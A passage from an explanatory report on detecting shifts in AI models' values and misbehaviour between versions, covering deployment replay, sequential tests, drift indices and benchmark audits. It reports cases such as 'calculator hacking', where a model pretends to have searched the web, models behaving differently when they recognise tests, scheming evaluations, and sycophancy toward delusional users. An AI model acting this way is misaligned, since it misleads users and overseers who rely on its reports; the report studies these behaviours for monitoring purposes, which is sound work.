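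The typical forecast was fairly close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored both methods by how probable each made the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

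The simulation had smaller errors than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The first result isn't enough reason to trust the simulation for the changes that matter, because nobody knows before the release which categories will change, and picking them afterwards handicaps a method that always predicts no change. Together, these results suggest that the simulation contains real information about large changes, but also enough error to predict changes where there are none.

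### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can fail because GPT-5.4's users write different openings from GPT-5.2's, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. The users and the model then matched the real deployment, so any gap between the replayed rate and the real rate came from the simulated environment. The gap between GPT-5.4's results on its own users' openings and on those of GPT-5.2's users showed the effect of the change in openings.

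The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The factor-of-21 error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers suspect that the main problem was that their software generated answers differently from the live service, and they have since fixed the software.

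Anyone who uses replay to look for shifts should also replay a model on its own traffic. This is a null test for the simulation, since the model has not changed. Comparing the new version's replayed answers with the old version's original answers is risky, because a flaw in the simulation would look like a change in the model. Replaying both versions is safer because flaws that affect both equally cancel out. A flaw that affects only the new version's use of a tool would still look like a change in the model.

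Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviours, not value profiles, but OpenAI suggests in its summary that the method could work for "any deployment-time model property". The design does carry over, since a labeller can mark values in replayed answers as easily as a grader can mark lies. The size of the errors will probably differ. Most of the misbehaviours appeared in fewer than 100 of every 100,000 answers, while helpfulness appeared in about 23,000 of every 100,000 subjective conversations, so chance matters far less for common values. But value shifts can be much smaller, and an error of a factor of 1.5 would hide a relative fall of 7%, like the one in helpfulness between the two Sonnets.

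Emotional reliance (encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the model) is perhaps the category closest to a value such as warmth. The simulation predicted that its rate would fall slightly, but the rate rose about two and a half times. One category is weak evidence, but the wrong prediction is a reason to check how well replay predicts changes in values before relying on it.

### Variation within one deployment

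Williams and colleagues also tracked weekly misbehaviour rates during each model's deployment. For the median category, the rate varied more within a single deployment than from one release to the next. The change between releases was larger only in the top quarter of categories. GPT-5.4 isn't in this comparison because its data cover only two weeks.

The researchers warn that OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during these deployments, so the variation doesn't come from the users alone. Chance probably contributes too. The GPT-5.2 sample has about 200,000 conversations from just over seven weeks, so a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about three times a week on average, and could easily appear once in one week and five times in the next.

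Comparing one week before a release with one week after it can't show that the release caused a change no larger than the usual variation between weeks. The evidence that helpfulness fell between the two Sonnets comes from this kind of comparison, with about a week of data for each. Common values may be steadier than rare misbehaviours, but this has to be measured. An analyst should collect several weeks of data from each version, keep a dated record of changes to the system prompt, and check whether the difference between versions is clearly larger than the usual difference between weeks. An A/B test avoids most of the problem because both versions run in the same weeks, so anything that affects both equally cancels out.

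### What replay leaves out

Replay normally covers only the next answer, so it won't reveal whether a new version gradually becomes warmer over a long conversation, or whether its first answer makes people more willing to confide in it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but the course of a conversation may affect a value such as warmth more than it affects whether a model gives a forbidden answer.

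The old version also affects the openings, since one that ends at the user's fifth message contains four of the old version's answers. The new version may continue in the same tone, which would make the two versions look more alike than they are. Using only first messages avoids this but leaves out everything people say later. An analyst can compare the results for first messages and later ones to see whether the difference between versions shrinks as the conversation gets longer.

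Tool use is harder to replay, since a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model could do damage if it acted on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. At first, a model shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

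Replay can also detect only the behavior that its openings elicit. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. This limit matters less for the rare values in the Claude data. Dominance appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, so if single answers expressed it as often, 200,000 openings would yield about 20 examples. That is enough to show that the model expresses the value, but too few to detect a modest change.

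### Replay for outsiders

People without access to a company's private conversations can replay public ones instead. Williams and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 rewrite the last answer in 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates of how often the models misbehave differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used the openings of recent ChatGPT conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 63.9% of the time.

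*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. WildChat prompts even provoked calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in deployment. Predictions based on WildChat were much less accurate for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with tools and long tasks, where the errors were about 37 times as large on one measure. A model's private reasoning helps a grader judge whether the model meant to deceive, but outsiders usually can't see it. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though estimates of concealed uncertainty became much worse.

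Researchers can also use public openings to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat openings to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 check each answer for anything misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this means that ordinary conversations reveal serious risks or that both rankings mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts.

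To study values, an outsider could give the same WildChat openings to an old and a new version of a model and label the values expressed in both sets of answers. The outsider would have to collect the old version's answers while it is still available. This would compare the two versions fairly on those openings, but the result may not apply to today's users. Two thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Hicke and Tomlinson found that creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations among WildChat's occasional users, compared with 3.5% among Copilot's. Many other WildChat messages follow a fixed template and seem to come from software.

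The outsider could weight each task by its share of current traffic, if the company publishes those shares. Even then, a model reached through a programming interface may lack the chat app's system prompt and safeguards. OpenAI's researchers ran their WildChat tests with the company's full safety system, so an outsider's results could be less accurate than theirs.

### Fixed test questions

Researchers more often compare versions with a fixed set of written questions. The questions can stay the same for years, anyone can use them, and they can target tendencies that rarely appear in ordinary conversations, as Kaplan's questions about self-interest do. But models can often recognise the questions as tests.

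Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of tests. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, so replay looked almost exactly like real use. The usual clue that a transcript came from a test was its format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file with a particular name.

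A model that can recognise a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it answers, so the researchers also checked GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit statements that it was being evaluated. These appeared in 26.8% of answers in a set of tests for scheming (the covert pursuit of hidden goals) and 1.2% in tests for cheating on tasks, compared with 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in replayed ones. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

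Experiments can show a false shift if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose two versions are equally cautious with real users, but the newer one recognises more of the test questions and answers those more carefully. Its measured caution would rise, although users would notice no difference. Experiments could also miss a real decline in caution if it appears only when the model doesn't suspect a test.

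OpenAI's comparison used exam problems, programming tasks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. A plain question about whether to leave a job might be much harder to recognise as a test. An analyst can check this by mixing such questions with real messages and asking each version to identify the tests. The analyst can also give every new release the same set of opening messages from real conversations. This set is as stable as a fixed test and resembles ordinary use, but it gradually becomes outdated, so the analyst should add a fresh set from time to time and run both sets on at least one release.

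## How can a shift be caught while a model is in use?

A/B tests and replays compare two versions that the analyst already knows about. But a company may also rewrite a system prompt or update a model between releases, so an analyst who wants to catch these changes has to keep checking the profile. Running a significance test every day and stopping at the first significant result raises the false alarm rate far above the nominal 5%.

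### Why daily tests raise false alarms

Each test at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, and testing daily repeats that risk. The table shows how often an unchanged model would set off at least one alarm.

| Number of daily tests | Testing each day's conversations separately | Testing all conversations so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
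| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |

The last column rises more slowly because successive tests share most of their data, but it still approaches 100%. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, point out that anyone who keeps sampling until an ordinary test gives a significant result is certain to get one eventually.

Li measured how often a common method of monitoring an automated judge raises false alarms. The method retests a moving window of recent scores after every new score. Among runs in which nothing had changed, it raised an alarm in 75% of those on assistant answers and 67% of those on summaries. A test designed for continuous use did so in 3%.

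If the analyst knows in advance how many times they will look, a stricter threshold is enough. For five equally spaced looks, it is 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. But this plan doesn't allow a sixth look, so it suits a two-week trial better than open-ended monitoring.

### Betting against "no change"

Monitoring can use the same kind of bet as e-values, starting with one dollar against the null hypothesis. With each new conversation, the bettor bets the whole payoff from the previous bet, and the running total is called an *e-process*.

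Suppose a model has expressed caution in 5% of conversations, and a bettor who starts with 1 dollar suspects that the rate has risen to 7.5%. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by 7.5/5, or 1.5, after each conversation with caution, and by 92.5/95, or about 0.974, after each one without. If the rate is still 5%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.5 + 0.95 × 0.974, or 1. In that case, by a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check after every conversation and raise the alarm at 20 dollars, with a false alarm rate of at most 5% no matter how long the monitoring lasts.

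If the rate has risen to 7.5%, the wealth typically reaches 20 dollars after about 520 conversations. But if it has risen only to 6%, the bettor slowly loses money, because the bet was designed for a larger rise. The bettor can avoid this by using earlier conversations to decide how to bet on the next one, or by spreading the starting dollar over many different bets.

A *confidence sequence* does for estimates what an e-process does for tests. It gives an interval after every observation, and with 95% probability *all* the intervals contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value only at one sample size chosen in advance.

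### Learning the bet from the answers

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, train a small neural network to place the bets. The test has four steps:

1. Give the same prompt to the baseline model and the current one, and score each answer from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity.
2. Put both scores through the network, which turns each into a number φ between −½ and ½.
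3. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(baseline score) − φ(current score)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
4. Raise the alarm if the wealth has reached 20. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and continue.

If both models produce the same distribution of scores, the two φ terms have the same average, so with a tolerance of zero the bet is fair whatever the network has learned. The network trains only on earlier scores because it must place each bet before it receives the new ones.

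A tolerance ε of 0.0038 reduces the bettor's wealth by about 0.4% on every prompt, so the bets make money only if the models differ by more than that. ε limits the largest difference in average φ that any permitted network could detect. This limit is hard to interpret for toxicity scores, but easier for a value that the labeller marks as present (1) or absent (0). The largest possible difference is then just under the difference between the rates at which the two models express the value, so a tolerance of 0.02 allows a change of about two percentage points.

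If the models differ by no more than ε, the test is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm. It is also guaranteed to eventually detect a larger difference, provided the network learns well enough.

Richter and colleagues tried the test on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They removed the models' safety training in stages, producing ten altered copies of each. With up to 2,000 prompts and the tolerance set to zero, the test detected even the least altered copies of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for copies that had changed more. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the test raised false alarms in one of 24 runs for Llama and none for the other two. An ordinary test repeated after every batch raised them in two of 24 runs for two of the models. That difference is too small to show much by itself, but it agrees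 with the theory.

They also showed how to choose a tolerance. In one experiment, they set it to the distance between Llama's answers under two sets of sampling settings, which included different temperatures. The test then detected all five copies that had received extra training on unrelated tasks, such as turning code into text. All five had become more toxic.

A tolerance based on a large but acceptable change can make a test miss an equally large change of another kind. In a test of translation quality, the tolerance was set to the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. For Llama 3 8B this effect was small, and the test nearly always detected a switch to Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, within 100 prompts. For Llama 3 70B, the examples raised the average quality score from 0.079 to 0.121, and the test did not detect a switch to Aya-23-35B, which scored 0.123, in up to 600 prompts.

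As with replay, the company has to keep the old version running or store enough of its answers. Richter and colleagues warn that the test can miss a change confined to very unusual prompts, such as a hidden backdoor. The test allows only one overall tolerance for several behaviours, so an analyst who wants a separate tolerance for each value has to run separate tests and correct for the number of tests.

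### Counting mentions as they arrive

Lindon and Malek's test is for counts in several categories, so it fits mention shares directly. It uses a Dirichlet distribution to spread the bettor's dollar over every possible set of new shares. The bettor's wealth is the probability of the observed counts, averaged over those sets, divided by the probability of the same counts under the baseline shares.

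In the invented example with four groups of values, the baseline shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the dollar is spread evenly, the wealth after *n* mentions, with counts *S*₁ to *S*₄, is

6 × *S*₁! × *S*₂! × *S*₃! × *S*₄! / [ (*n* + 3)! × 0.4^*S*₁ × 0.3^*S*₂ × 0.2^*S*₃ × 0.1^*S*₄ ].

Suppose the first 120 mentions include 40 practical, 30 epistemic, 20 social and 30 protective ones. At the baseline shares, we would expect 48, 36, 24 and 12. The wealth is about 264, well above 20, so the shares have changed. Because the shares must add up to 100%, we can't tell from the test whether protective values became more common or the other groups became rarer.

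The formula also assumes that the baseline shares are known exactly. An analyst who estimates them from last month's sample will get them slightly wrong, and a test that runs long enough will detect that error and raise a false alarm.

Lindon and Malek's method for comparing two versions that run side by side avoids this problem. It counts only the conversations in which the value appears and records which version each came from. If each version gets half the traffic and both express caution equally often, the next cautious conversation is equally likely to come from either. This remains true if caution becomes more common every weekend, as long as both versions' rates rise by the same factor.

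Suppose the true rate of cautious conversations is 5% for the old version and 7.5% for the new one. After 2,400 conversations with each, we would expect 120 cautious ones from the old version and 180 from the new. With those counts, the wealth is about 30, enough for an alarm. The confidence sequence for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from 1.01 to 2.24, while an ordinary 95% interval would run from 1.20 to 1.90. The confidence sequence is wider because it remains valid whenever we check the results. A single test planned in advance would need only about 1,500 conversations per version for an 80% chance of detecting this change.

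Lindon and Malek give two examples from a streaming company. The first compared two sign-up pages. Their sign-up rates varied so much over time that no constant rate fitted the data, and a confidence sequence that assumed constant rates became empty. The ratio between the two rates was stable, however, and the method identified the better page in about one week instead of the planned nine. In the second example, a new software version stopped some videos from starting, and the method detected this in less than a second. With heavy traffic, the method could also quickly detect shifts in commonly expressed values, though labelling takes time and most changes in values are much smaller than a software failure.

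All these calculations treat mentions or conversations as independent. Clustering makes the wealth grow too easily, so the guarantee fails unless the analyst samples one conversation per user and tests one value at a time. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) develops confidence sequences that allow for clustering.

### When did the change begin?

An alarm always comes some time after the change. In one of Li's runs, the judge's scoring instructions changed at item 300 but the alarm came at item 735, so anyone who looked for a cause around item 735 would have found nothing. *Change-point methods* estimate when the change began.

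The oldest of these methods is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Every day, the analyst takes the amount by which the rate exceeds the baseline, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running sum, which is reset to zero if it becomes negative. This example uses a baseline of 5%, an allowance of 0.25 percentage points, and an alarm when the sum reaches 1 percentage point.

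| Day | Rate of caution | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 5.1% | 0 |
| 3 | 4.9% | 0 |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 0.35 |
| 6 | 5.5% | 0.60 |
| 7 | 5.7% | 1.05 |

The alarm comes on day 7, but the sum was last at zero on day 4, so the shift probably began on day 5. The analyst can then check what the company changed that day.

A CUSUM's false alarm rate is unknown until someone calibrates its threshold on data without a change. Li calibrated a closely related method, Page–Hinkley, on 60 unchanged streams. It then kept false alarms below the 10% target, but caught the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs on assistant answers and 40% on summaries, far fewer than the e-process. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) combines an e-process, which guarantees the alarm's error rate, with an estimate of when the change began. The method tests whether a model's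 stated probabilities are accurate, so it would need to be adapted to detect shifts in values.

### Drift indices have no error rate

Many companies monitor their statistical models with a *drift index*, a single number for the distance between two distributions. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on credit-risk models, lists stability indices among the usual checks. The best known is the *population stability index*, which adds up

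(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

over all categories. By a common rule of thumb, a result below 0.1 means stability and one above 0.25 means a major shift. For the invented example, in which the protective share rises from 10% to 25%, the index is 0.16.

The index is 0.16 whether the shares come from 120 mentions or 12 million, and the thresholds are the same for any sample size. But chance produces larger differences in smaller samples. If *K* is the number of categories and *n* the number of independent mentions in each sample, chance alone produces an average index of about 2(*K* − 1)/*n*. With 1,000 conversations per version, or 4,000 mentions, this average is 0.002 for the five top-level Claude categories. For the 266 narrower clusters it is about 0.13, which the rule of thumb would class as a moderate shift even though nothing had changed. Richter and colleagues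 make the same objection to distance measures in general, which provide an estimate but no rule for deciding whether it reflects a real difference.

An index is still useful for ranking weeks by how unusual they are. To use it for alarms, an analyst can set the threshold from null tests.

### Choosing the baseline, window and tolerance

Even a test with a perfect guarantee will raise unwanted alarms if its null hypothesis is too strict. Rates can vary from week to week during a single deployment, as they did in OpenAI's misbehaviour data. A null hypothesis that the rate is exactly 5% is then false in nearly every week, and a sensitive test will correctly reject it even though the model hasn't changed.

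The tolerance should therefore be based on the ordinary variation between weeks. Suppose one model has eight weeks of data, with 100,000 conversations a week, and its weekly rate of caution has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.07 points. If weeks are independent, a single new week is unusual at the 5% level when it differs from the eight-week average by about 0.75 points. With four new weeks, an average difference of about 0.4 points is enough. Labelling ten times as many conversations per week would hardly help, because most of the variation is between weeks.

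The test in *Which Loans, Not How Many* takes each month's total count as given, so a rise or fall in the overall level can't set off an alarm. Lindon and Malek's comparison of two versions removes variation shared by both in much the same way.

A one-day window catches a large, sudden change quickly, while a one-month window can detect a smaller change but dilutes one that began yesterday. An analyst can cover both cases by running a short and a long window and dividing the error allowance between them.

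A baseline that moves with the data can miss a slow change. If caution rises by 0.1 points a week for twenty weeks, no week differs much from the one before, but the total rise is 2 points. A fixed baseline would reveal that rise, but it gradually becomes outdated as the users change, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for systems that learn or face changing inputs. The best baseline is a frozen copy of the old model that answers a sample of each week's conversation openings, because it shows how the old model would respond to current users.

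### When the name stays the same

Outsiders have a harder problem because a company can update a model without changing the name that people use to reach it. The best-known early study of changes over time, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023. According to Kaplan's summary, performance changed greatly on several tasks, while answers from the same version disagreed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when the researchers asked again. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that these were openly different versions. The study therefore showed that a product could change a lot in three months, but not that a model had changed under a fixed name.

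Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) report evidence of such a change in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface (API), where it was called "gpt-5-chat-latest". In each 20-turn conversation, another language model, Kimi K2, played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. GPT-5 graded the replies for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery and treating delusions as true, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing and suggesting outside help.

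In mid-August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By early October, that ratio had roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o's results were similar in both rounds of testing, so a general change in the test or the grader is unlikely to explain the reversal.

The evidence is limited to 14 opening prompts, and the August results came from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, whose set-up the researchers largely reused. A small difference early in a 20-turn conversation can also grow as the simulated user reacts to it. Even so, a reversal this large probably reflects a real change in the model or its settings. The change wasn't necessarily secret, since a name ending in "latest" suggests that the company may update the model it refers to.

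API results may also differ from what people see in the app. In October, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. Someone who monitors only the API could miss a change in the app, or report one that app users never saw. A new system prompt can cause such a change even when the weights stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

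### Proof of a change is not proof of a change in values

Several methods can cheaply detect that a model has changed in some way. *You've Changed* compares the linguistic and psychological features of two samples of text, and could tell apart five OpenAI models and Llama 3 70B. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an API's answers with those of an authentic copy of the model on the tester's own computer. The test can detect harmful extra training and *quantisation*, in which the provider stores the model's weights less precisely to save money.

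Chauvin and colleagues' method needs only one token, or word-piece, of output. They send the letter "x" repeatedly and record the probabilities that the model assigns to its most likely first tokens. A permutation test then checks whether the average log probabilities have changed. On small open models, this could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) works without them by finding prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model alters how often each one appears.

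Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if the difference between two neighbouring 24-hour windows was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. No provider confirmed a change, although one said it made changes regularly.

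These tests detect almost any difference, including many that have nothing to do with values. New graphics processors or quantised weights can shift the probabilities slightly without changing the advice. In one of the 37 cases, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which probably means the provider had altered only how the system converts tokens into text. Shorter sentences or fewer lists can likewise trigger a test of writing style. The size of the signal doesn't help much either, because a large change in the first token after "x" is weak evidence of how the model would answer someone thinking about leaving a job.

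The values a model expresses could shift without setting off an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could make answers shorter without affecting the first token, and shorter answers may express fewer values. They suggest using their method to trigger more thorough tests. To track value profiles, an evaluator could check the API every hour and, after an alarm, give the model a stored set of real openings. The same frozen labeller would then mark the values in the new answers and in answers saved before the alarm.

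## What shifts have been measured so far?

The most direct evidence on how expressed values differ between versions in ordinary use comes from Anthropic's July 2026 comparison of three Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic sampled 309,815 subjective conversations from Claude.ai, split equally between the models and the 20 most common languages, which gives about 5,200 for each model in each language. According to The Decoder, all of them came from the same two weeks in May 2026, so the time of year can't explain differences between these models, though it might explain those between the two Sonnets in the 2025 data.

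Claude marked each of 339 values as present or absent in every conversation, and recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. The researchers adjusted for these three factors and reduced the 339 labels to four axes, based on which values tend to appear together. One axis runs from deference (accommodation, respect for preferences) to caution (responsible guidance, harm reduction). The others run from warmth to rigour, from depth to brevity, and from candour to execution, which covers values such as optimisation and a focus on results.

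A model's position on an axis is the average position of its conversations, measured in standard deviations from the average of all conversations. The table shows three of the axes. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as leaning towards rigour, and its value of 0.07 is calculated from the other two models' positions.

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | 0.14 deference | 0.09 deference | 0.24 caution |
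| Warmth or rigour | 0.17 warmth | 0.10 rigour | about 0.07 rigour |
| Depth or brevity | 0.14 brevity | 0.08 brevity | 0.23 depth |

On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leans towards candour and Opus 4.6 towards execution. Anthropic also had Claude describe how each value appeared in the conversation. Opus 4.7 more often warned of risks without being asked, challenged false assumptions and criticised the user's work. Sonnet 4.6 joked, comforted people and affirmed their ideas, while Opus 4.6 got straight to the point.

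The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is the closest thing here to a shift between successive releases. Opus 4.7 is 0.33 standard deviations further towards caution and 0.31 further towards depth. Anthropic's article gives no confidence intervals, but with about 103,000 conversations per model, chance doesn't explain a gap of 0.33. That gap is about 75 standard errors if the conversations are independent, and still more than 40 with a design effect of 3.

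The difference between single conversations is modest, though. If positions on the axis are normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 one about 59% of the time. The choice of model accounts for about 3% of the variation between conversations on this axis.

### What the axes can't show

All the positions are relative to the average of these three models. With equal samples, the three positions on an axis must add up to zero, and the published figures for caution and depth do, apart from rounding. So Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 may "lean towards deference" only because Opus 4.7 is so cautious, and adding a fourth model would move all three. The same arithmetic gives Opus 4.7 a rigour score of 0.07, slightly less than Opus 4.6's 0.10, although Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7 leans towards rigour the most. Small differences in sample size might explain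 the mismatch.

Labelling each value as present or absent mostly avoids closure, but placing models on an axis between two groups of values brings back some of the ambiguity. A model can move towards caution on such an axis by warning people more often or by accommodating them less often. The descriptions of unprompted warnings suggest that Opus 4.7 warns people more often. Each model's rates for the 339 values would show whether it also accommodates them less often.

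Some values also affect more than one axis. Accommodation and respect for preferences move a conversation towards both deference and brevity. If Opus 4.7 expressed these two values less often, it would move towards both caution and depth, so its two largest shifts may partly be the same shift.

The ends of an axis are not always opposites. Anthropic writes that the more Claude expresses values at one end, the less it tends to express those at the other. The Decoder reports that this holds for deference and caution and for warmth and rigour, but that depth and brevity can appear in the same conversation, as can candour and execution. A new version that expressed more of both values in such a pair would stay at the same point on the axis.

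Even with these controls, the differences between models could have other causes. Each model may attract different users even within a task, and the app's system prompt may differ between models. Adjusting for users' values may also hide part of a real difference. The results also depend on the choice to weight languages equally. English counts for one twentieth of the total, so if the gap between two models is wider in English than in other languages, English speakers will notice a bigger change than the table shows.

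The four axes capture 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. If the 339 values were unrelated and varied equally, four axes could capture only 4/339 of the variation, or 1.2%, so the axes reflect real patterns in which values go together. But the 15% is a share of the variation between conversations. The axes could capture most of the difference between the models or very little of it, because they were chosen without regard to which model was answering. This has an advantage, since axes chosen to separate the models would have separated them partly by chance. On each axis, roughly 250 to 280 of the 339 values have less than average influence, and a shift among those could easily go unnoticed.

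Anthropic argues that the method measures something real because the results match people's impressions. Users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, staff had described it as relatively transparent and humble, and the company had called Sonnet 4.6 warm when it launched. This match makes it unlikely that the labels are mostly noise, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the differences. The Decoder points out that agreement with Anthropic's own descriptions isn't an independent check. The staff knew which model they were using and what character the company had intended. In addition, the labeller was Sonnet 4.6, which may respond to a hedging style much as a user does.

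A blind test would be more convincing. Readers could see one unlabeled conversation from each of two models and pick the more cautious model. If their judgments of caution matched the axis, they would pick Opus 4.7 over Opus 4.6 about 59% of the time, and about 230 pairs would be enough to distinguish that from guessing.

### What fixed questions have found

People outside the companies that develop the models have mostly compared versions by asking each one the same questions. Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026) followed moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan lists it with several other studies of change in deployed models and notes that none gives the resolution of its measurement, so a reader can't tell the reported changes from noise.

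*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's moral reasoning can shift markedly with each new version. The researchers acknowledge that they used few dilemmas and didn't test whether rewording the prompts changed the answers.

Rewording matters because a new version may simply react differently to the format of a question. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) describes this with the formula

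*P* = σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*),

where *P* is the probability of a given answer and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's leaning apart from the format, *m* is how easily the framing sways it, and *s* controls how decisive it is. The sign before *m* depends on how the question is framed.

Suppose θ is 0.5 and *s* is 1 in both versions of a model, but *m* rises from 0 to 0.5. The old version gives the answer 62% of the time in either framing. The new version gives it 73% in one framing and 50% in the other. A researcher who used only one framing would report a rise of 11 points or a fall of 12, although the model's leaning hasn't changed. The average over both framings is still 62%.

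Question order can have a similar effect. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same items repeatedly over several weeks. Every model's scores jumped after one day, most likely because the order of the items had changed. After that the drift was slow, growing by 0.06 to 0.14 points between day 1 and day 25 for the presidential actions. In this study, switching models changed the scores more than waiting a few weeks did. After 25 days, Gemini and the Claude models differed from their own earlier scores by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, compared with 0.67 to 0.88 between different models on the same day.

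Fan, Li and colleagues were more explicit about noise in *The Moving Target* (2026). They tested twelve open models, three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Each model answered 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, social bias and safety, in three prompt formats. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and BBQ tests whether it relies on stereotypes.

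| | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 42.5 | 51.3 | 24.7 |
| Qwen, BBQ | 40.7 | 65.0 | 43.0 |
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 50.8 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemma, BBQ | 31.7 | 30.3 | 65.0 |

Fan and colleagues found that scores changed by an average of 8.00 percentage points, up or down, from one model generation to the next (95% interval 7.57 to 9.12). Nearly half of the changes (47.5%) were for the worse. The average stayed between 6.36 and 9.43 points when they left out any one benchmark or line of models. When they simulated models with no drift, chance alone produced an average change of 2.22 points.

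Fan and colleagues call this a descriptive result, not a significance test. They kept only the totals, not the answer to each question, so they couldn't compare versions question by question or estimate how much the choice of 200 questions mattered. Both changes in a line also depend on the same middle generation, which probably makes the interval too narrow.

Part of the drift may come from the format. One of the three prompts asked the model to reason first and took the last option letter in the reply as its answer, but replies were limited to 64 tokens. A wordier model version might reach that limit before answering, and the software would then score a letter from its reasoning. None of the robustness checks left out a prompt format, so it isn't clear how much this contributed. The benchmarks also score answers as right or wrong, so a lower score on TruthfulQA could mean a change in knowledge.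 The audit is good evidence that an old score shouldn't be reused for a new version, but it provides little evidence about values.

### Scenarios that set values against each other

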